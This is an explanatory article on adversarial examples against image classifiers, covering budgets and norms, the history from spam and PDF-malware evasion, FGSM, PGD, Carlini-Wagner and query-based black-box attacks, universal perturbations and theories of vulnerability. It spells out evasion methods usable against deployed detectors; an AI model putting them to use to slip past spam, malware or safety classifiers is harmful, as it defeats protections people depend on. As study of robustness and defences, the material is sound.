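# Adversarial examples and adversarial training

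## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true label stays the same. The input is usually a photograph with a little noise added. A person can still recognize what the photograph shows, but a network that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. The attacker computes this noise from the model or a similar one; random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the model's answer.

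Researchers described the effect in spam filters in 2004 and in deep neural networks in 2013, and have since proposed many defences. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for the small changes to inputs that most harm the current model's performance, and train the model on the altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it among three classes of defence that have held up, though they usually reduce accuracy on unaltered data and make training more expensive. Most of the evidence comes from image classification.

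### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a label. A picture from CIFAR-10, the dataset that appears most often in this literature, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The input x is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The network passes them through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions and outputs one score per class. The label, f(x), is the class with the highest score. The network's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers that researchers write as θ, determine how it computes the scores.

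Training requires a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the network is on an image x whose correct label is y. The common choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

A function's gradient lists how fast its result changes with each number it depends on. Standard training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∂L/∂θ. The training program computes this gradient on a batch of images, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

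An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, ∂L/∂x. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Moving the pixels along the gradient raises the loss, so the correct label becomes less probable. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the weight gradient used in training, so the tools for training a network are enough to attack it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step to raise the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

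### The definition

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, state the definition in general form. Let Δ be the perturbation set, meaning all the changes that the attacker is allowed to make. A change δ succeeds against an image x with correct label y if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ.

For images, Δ nearly always contains every change up to size ε, called the budget, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ y with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Any wrong label counts, although some attackers aim for a particular one.

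The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and most papers use one of two. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to ε, whereas under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

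The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this is eight steps on that scale, or about 3% of the range. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is much smaller, at 0.5. An attacker could reach this limit by changing one value by half its range, or by changing every value by a little over 2/255.

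The formula does not check that the true label stays the same. Researchers choose an ε small enough that it should, a judgement about human perception that they make once for a whole dataset. This judgement is easy to defend when ε is very small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to separate two images that differ by less than that. They then used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph. On that network's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

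The definition fails when the budget is too large. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label them all correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, reasoning that the attack in that test must have been too weak.

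### Datasets and their budgets

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, far larger than for photographs, because each pixel is in effect either ink or blank paper and people can read the digits through heavy noise. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The usual budgets for both are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is the closest of the four to practical computer vision. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

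The budgets for the photographs are conventions taken from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Croce and colleagues, who set it up, call robustness to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient, so a classifier that withstands every change of 8/255 has met only a minimum requirement. An attacker outside the laboratory might rotate the image or shift its colours, and neither norm describes such changes well.

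### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute ∂L/∂x exactly. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either work from the model's outputs or attack a substitute model and hope that the same examples fool the target. Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat to a commercial system. Researchers still test defences mainly in the white-box setting, because they want to measure worst-case performance and because a defence that depends on secret weights fails once the weights leak.

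Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, so an image counts as an error if even one δ succeeds. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave the image unchanged. Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run the best attacks they have and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may later lower it.

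Adversarial examples are inputs given to a model after it has been trained. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion, and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. A poisoner might, for instance, put a small sticker on pictures of stop signs, label them as speed limit signs, and add them to a training set, so that the trained network classifies any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign. Adversarial examples work even on networks trained on correct data.

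### Discovery

The first adversarial examples were emails. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek. These filters add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer can get a readable message through by misspelling the few words with the highest weights and adding words typical of legitimate email.

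For some years it seemed possible that nonlinear models would be harder to fool than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to evade their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious samples. Biggio and Roli think the success rate was low because the attack could defeat a linear classifier but was too crude for a nonlinear one.

Their own group followed the gradient instead. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) started from a malicious PDF and changed it step by step to lower the detector's suspicion score, keeping the total change under a fixed limit. They only added keywords, because removing content can corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack was almost as effective when they assumed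 no knowledge of the model and used a substitute trained on just 100 files.

Neural networks looked much safer than the linear detectors in these tests because the attacker's search stalled. The networks' scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, it could get past these regions. This was an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help the attacker find them.

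Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon without thinking about security. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers wanted to see what deep networks had learned about the objects they recognized, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. The search worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet, an influential early ImageNet network, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers named these altered inputs "adversarial examples".

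Adversarial changes can cause more errors than much stronger random noise. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits barely legible, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples computed for one network could fool another, even one trained on a separate half of the data. The effect was modest at the original size, with the second network getting 5.9% of the altered images wrong, against 2.4% with random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A quirk of one training run is unlikely to have produced such a large difference.

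The two groups posed slightly different problems. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, while Biggio and colleagues fixed a limit on the change and looked for the most damaging one within it. Later work on defences mostly adopted the fixed limit, so the definition above includes a budget. Biggio and Roli argue that a fixed limit also suits security better, because an attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop at one that barely works.

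Standard training gives almost no protection against such an attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, at the budget of 0.3. Stronger attacks are used on CIFAR-10 by RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and ranks them by their lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other reported attack. The last entry, a common type of image network called WideResNet-28-10 with standard training, classifies 94.78% of the clean images correctly, but 0.0% when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The top entry, an adversarially trained network, classifies 93.68% of the clean images correctly and 73.71% under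 attack.

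## How is the error-maximizing noise found?

### The worst noise for a linear score

The calculation is simplest for a linear model, such as the early spam filters, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score as far as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows. Each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximize the sum one term at a time. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|wᵢ|. The best change is

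δ = ε·sign(w),

where sign turns each positive weight into +1 and each negative one into −1. The score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Mathematicians write this as ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative. At the usual budget of 8/255, the worst noise moves the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. Random noise that adds or subtracts 8/255 at each value produces terms of the same size, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n such terms is typically about √n times the size of one term away from zero, so random noise moves the score by about √3,072 × 8/255 × m, or 1.7m. The worst noise is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective. To match it, random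 noise would have to change each value by more than the whole range from black to white.

The advantage grows with the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues write the worst-case change as εmn, and point out that n can grow without any pixel changing by more than ε. For a 299 × 299-pixel colour photograph, a common input size on ImageNet, the ratio is about 518 instead of 55.

An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the change, so the attacker should change inputs with larger weights more. The best change is δ = ε·w/‖w‖₂, which points in the same direction as the weight vector and raises the score by ε‖w‖₂. With equal weights and the usual budget of 0.5, the score rises by about 28m, compared with 0.5m for a random change of the same length, so the ratio is again about 55.

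### One step against a deep network

A deep network is not linear, but over a small enough region its loss is close to linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∂L/∂x. Then, for a small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ.

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker has to maximize g·δ, which is the linear problem again with g in place of w. The solution is

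δ = ε·sign(g).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, needs only one gradient calculation per image. It uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes by the same amount as one with a large gradient.

The approximation is exact for logistic regression, which computes a linear score and turns it into a probability for one of two classes. The change that most lowers the correct class's score therefore also raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the test digits without noise and 99% with FGSM noise at ε = 0.25. Since the gradient's sign depends only on the weights and the label, every 3 received the same pattern of noise and every 7 received its negative. A person looking at the pattern would see no connection to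 either digit.

For deeper models, the loss isn't guaranteed to stay close to linear over the whole budget, but FGSM still worked. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1, on inputs that the researchers had rescaled. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

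### Many small steps

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may have changed by the time the attacker has moved the full distance. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
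3. Project the result back into the perturbation set. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∂L/∂x at xᵗ)),

where Π stands for the projection. The attacker climbs the loss, and the word "descent" in the name comes from treating this as descent on the negative of the loss.

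A two-pixel example shows why the small steps help. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels in units of the budget, so both must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss changes by a + 2b − 4b². At the original image, where a = b = 0, the gradient is (1, 2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves straight to a = 1, b = 1. This changes the loss by 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so the single large step lowers the loss that the attack was meant to raise.

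Now suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.25 from the same starting point. We leave out the random start to keep the arithmetic simple. The first step reaches a = 0.25, b = 0.25 and raises the loss by 0.5. The gradient there is (1, 0), so only a changes from then on. Three more steps reach a = 1, b = 0.25, where the loss is 1.25 above its starting value, the highest anywhere in the box. A fifth step would take a to 1.25, and the projection would return it to 1.

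The difference is also large on real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, and it reached 95.2% clean accuracy. FGSM at 8/255 reduced this to 32.7%. Seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, reduced it to 4.1%, and twenty steps reduced it to 3.5%, so most of the gain came in the first seven. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) gave a small network standard training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and it reached 91.61% accuracy. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, with three random starts per image, it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly. Durgule also recorded when the first error appeared on 3,000 of the images, and the failures peaked sharply at the first step, which covered only a quarter of the budget.

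For an ℓ2 budget, the step and the projection both change, while the rest stays the same. The attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

x′ = xᵗ + α·g/‖g‖₂.

If x′ is now further than ε from the original image x, the attacker shortens the total change to length ε without changing its direction, which gives x + ε·(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂. The attacker then again sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

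PGD can stop at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher somewhere else. This is one reason for the random start, since an attacker can run the search several times and keep the result with the highest loss. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD.

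The conjecture assumes that PGD is run well, which depends partly on the step size. In the two-pixel example, steps of 0.2 would make b alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 without settling on 0.25. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, checks at intervals whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, and if not, halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. The paper compared it with ordinary PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with the best fixed step and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. A sensible fixed step therefore usually weakens the attack only a little, though a bad one can weaken it much more on a particular model.

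### Choosing the wrong label, and choosing the loss

So far any wrong label has counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and wants the classifier to output t. The simplest way is to compute the loss as if t were the correct label and take a gradient step that lowers this loss instead of raising it, which makes t more probable.

This is much harder to do in one step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, on 1,000 images it had classified correctly. When any error counted, one signed step was always enough. When they picked the target at random from the other classes, one step succeeded only 2% of the time, even though they could try any step size. Repeated small steps succeeded 99% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's own attack always succeeded,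 and it could reach any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

Their attack differs from PGD in two ways. It looks for the smallest change that works instead of the most damaging change within a budget, and it replaces cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the class scores. Later researchers often take only the second idea and use it inside PGD. Write zᵢ for the network's score for class i. For an untargeted attack, the margin loss is

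max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y,

or in words, the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. It is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive as soon as a wrong class takes the lead. In the targeted version, the attacker instead lowers the gap between the best other class and t. Carlini and Wagner also add a setting, κ, that makes the search continue until t leads by at least that much, so that the classifier makes the error with high confidence.

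The reason for the change lies in the formula for the gradient of cross-entropy. If pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, then

∂L/∂x = (p_y − 1)·∂z_y/∂x + Σ pᵢ·∂zᵢ/∂x,

with the sum running over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0. All the coefficients are then tiny, and the gradient almost vanishes. In exact arithmetic this would not trouble PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. A computer, though, rounds very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero gives no direction to move in.

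Anyone can produce this effect without making a network more robust. Suppose the correct class's score is 2 higher than every other class's. Multiplying all the scores by 100 increases the gap to 200 but leaves every predicted label unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. Each wrong class now has a probability of at most about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient of cross-entropy is exactly zero. The gradient of the margin loss still points the attacker in the right direction, because it is the difference between two score gradients and doesn't involve probabilities.

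This happened with a defence called defensive distillation. Its developers trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's output probabilities, dividing all the scores by a constant such as 100 during training. They removed the division afterwards, which left the second network with scores about 100 times larger than usual. In Carlini and Wagner's copy of the defence, the absolute values of an image's scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. Tests with earlier attacks had suggested that distillation cut their success from 95% to 0.5%. With the margin loss, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried. They had already used a simpler method in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. There, they shrank the scores again before computing probabilities, made two other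 minor changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images.

On most models the choice of loss matters far less. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) puts the usual difference between the two losses at a few percentage points or less. A programming error made one of the defences it re-examined look like an exception, with PGD succeeding on 8.5% of images using cross-entropy and over 32% using the margin loss. The defence's developers had left out PGD's sign operation, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy can vary by several orders of magnitude. The general estimate fits Croce and Hein's results across the same 43 models, where switching ordinary PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss reduced average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%, a larger drop than the automatic step size produced.

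With the margin loss, the highest-scoring wrong class can change from one step to the next, which makes the search change direction. One remedy is to run PGD once for each wrong class, each time raising that class's score relative to the correct one. This takes many more runs and isn't always better, so *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) combines these runs with one on the ordinary margin loss.

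### Attacks without the weights

These methods all require the model's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a substitute model to attack a digit classifier. MetaMind, an online service, had trained the classifier for them on MNIST. It correctly classified 94.97% of the service's own validation images and returned only a label for each image, without scores.

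The researchers started with 150 digits, had the service label them, and trained a substitute on the results. They then made a new image from each old one by shifting every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of the substitute's gradient, had the service label the new images, and retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the collection. After six rounds, the substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly. This was good enough, because the attack only requires the substitute's gradients to resemble the target's. When the researchers used the substitute to compute FGSM noise with ε = 0.3, the service misclassified 84.24% of the perturbed digits. It still misclassified 78.72% when they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

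These rates depend heavily on the budget. Against a digit classifier that the team trained locally, 22.35% of the examples worked at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. The rates depend just as much on the two models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range from a few percent to almost 100%, and recommends computing the noise against several substitutes at once to improve the odds. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of the wide network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and PGD noise computed on one reduced the other's accuracy to 0.0%. Noise from a standard network was much less effective against an adversarially trained network of the same design, which still classified 86.0% of the images correctly.

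If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient directly and needs no substitute. The obvious way is to change one pixel value slightly, see how the loss changes, and go on to the next. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes thousands of queries for a single gradient, and for a large photograph hundreds of thousands. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a cheaper method that changes all the pixels at once. The attacker draws k random directions u₁, …, u_k, and queries the model a small distance σ forwards and backwards along each. In the form given by *Output Randomization* (2021), the estimate is

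ĝ = (1/2kσ) · Σ [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)]·uⱼ.

Close to x, the bracket is about 2σ times g·uⱼ, so it is large and positive for directions that raise the loss and negative for those that lower it. Weighting each direction by its bracket and averaging gives g, apart from random error that shrinks as k grows. The attacker then uses ĝ in PGD as if it were the true gradient.

Other query attacks don't use gradients at all. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the pixel values by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε separately for each colour, and queries the model. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class has shrunk, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the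 search goes on, and the search stops at the first misclassification. On ImageNet networks, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of its kind. AutoAttack includes it because gradient masking can't stop a search that never uses gradients.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks on deep networks above compute new noise for every image. For the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, a single pattern and its negative were enough for the whole dataset. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed a similar result for deep networks in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They looked for one pattern v, within a fixed size limit, that changes the network's label for most images when added to them.

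The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image into another class, adds that change to v, and projects v back into the budget. It repeats passes through the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

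The resulting pattern, computed from 10,000 training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, changed the labels of 84.0% of new ImageNet images on ResNet-152, then a leading network. The rates on five other networks ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. The budget is two and a half times the 4/255 now usual on ImageNet, but the researchers still describe the pattern as almost invisible. On GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of labels.

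A universal perturbation takes some work to compute, but the attacker then only has to add it to each picture. It can also transfer between networks. The pattern computed for VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the five other networks, so an attacker could use it on images and models that weren't used to compute it.

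## Why can such small noise change a network's answer?

Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial noise, but any explanation has to account for large regions of wrong answers close to ordinary images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found such regions around 100 CIFAR-10 images. They looked for the smallest change that altered an image's label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. Szegedy and colleagues had first suspected that adversarial examples were isolated points, which ordinary test images almost never hit. If so, the search should have become much harder after the first few directions. Instead, the distance to a wrong label grew slowly, and random mixtures of these directions also led to a wrong label nearby. With standard training, the changes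 were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In a linear model, thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in the score, as the calculation in the previous section shows. Developers make deep networks behave in much the same way so that they are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero.

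The best evidence for this view is the success of FGSM, which assumes that the loss is linear. FGSM also fools linear classifiers, such as the one that tells 3s from 7s, almost every time. The extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which researchers had previously blamed, cannot explain why linear models fail too.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) checked the assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. Their algorithm finds every region that a straight line between two inputs crosses. Under the strictest form of the linear explanation, the line from an image to its FGSM version would stay in a single region. Instead, it crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The median ratio between the two counts was 1.36 for a network with standard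 training.

This would matter little if the network had nearly the same slope in all those regions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250%, so the linear approximation is poor over the distance FGSM covers. FGSM can still succeed because the attacker only needs the loss to rise far enough, but linearity doesn't explain why the network classifies many images correctly after FGSM yet misclassifies them after PGD.

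Robust networks are a bigger problem for the linearity explanation, because they are more linear near the data. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines through input space in networks trained to resist attacks, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundaries between classes. This makes sense if networks are vulnerable because they are steep. Linearity makes a steep function easy to attack without causing the steepness, and a linear score with small enough weights is safe because it can change by at most ε‖w‖₁.

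### Useful but fragile features

A network might be steep in certain directions because they help it classify ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

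E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ ∈ Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, so the network will use this one too. An attacker can then reverse the feature with a change that nobody sees.

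To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and change the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now have the label "dog".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

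When the researchers chose the targets at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, even though a person would see a training set full of mistakes, with nothing to learn from. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same method gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for the original data.

In a second version, the target depended on the true class, so every cat, for example, was labeled "dog". A network that learned the visible shapes would classify ordinary cats as dogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. It must have learned something from the noise that also helps to identify real dogs.

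Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the training image. The new picture therefore contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. A network given standard training on these pictures had good accuracy on ordinary images and considerable robustness. When the researchers used a non-robust network to build the pictures, the trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Changing the training data can make a network more robust even if the training method stays the same.

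The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile features, so noise that reverses these features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures made with one network, a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given standard training instead.

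The first objection is that the noise may contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-target version. This weakens the evidence from the 63.3% and 87.9% figures. The second version is harder to explain by such traces, because its strong visible features point to the wrong answer, and a network should rely on them more than on faint traces of the right one.

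Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial noise contains no useful features. The method changes an image so that one network assigns it to the target class while ten others, trained separately, keep the correct label. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this noise fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD noise. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on the new noise classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD noise. The PGD result reproduced the original effect, though more weakly than in the first study.

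Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features, where the task was to tell black pictures from white ones. Each picture had a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier that looks at overall brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But for a ResNet-18 trained until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel could cause errors on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorizing the wrong labels.

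Replying to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that noise without useful features did not transfer, as their theory predicts. Their reading of the evidence seems fair, since both kinds of noise exist and ordinary PGD finds a good deal of the kind that contains useful features. Their definition of a useful non-robust feature is weaker than their experiment, because it would include a robust feature combined with useless, highly sensitive noise. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a similar reason.

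### High dimension

Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable when inputs have thousands of dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in high-dimensional spaces to gather close to the boundary of any large set. Suppose that each value in an image came independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, and that a classifier was wrong on 1% of such images. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the share of images within distance t of a misclassified image is at least Φ(t − 2.33), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At least half of all images would therefore lie within 2.33 of a misclassified image, and at least 99% within about 4.65.

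These distances stay the same as n grows, but the typical length of an image grows as √n. A change of length 4.65 is about 8% of the length of an image with 3,072 values, but 1.2% of the length of one with 150,528 values, the size of a standard ImageNet input. Under this assumption, a training method could help much only by reducing the error rate.

Real images are not spread out in this way. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the CIFAR-10 photographs in one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. The theorem also covers every classifier with a 1% error rate, so it would apply equally to people, who are not fooled by adversarial noise. Results of this kind show that no classifier can be robust on some distributions of data, but they don't show that natural images have such a distribution.

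Other proofs make assumptions about the network instead. The simplest case is a linear score w·x with random weights. The directions of w and x are then unrelated, so the score's typical size is only ‖w‖·‖x‖/√n. A step of length s along w changes the score by s‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√n can reverse its sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is less than 2% of the image's length.

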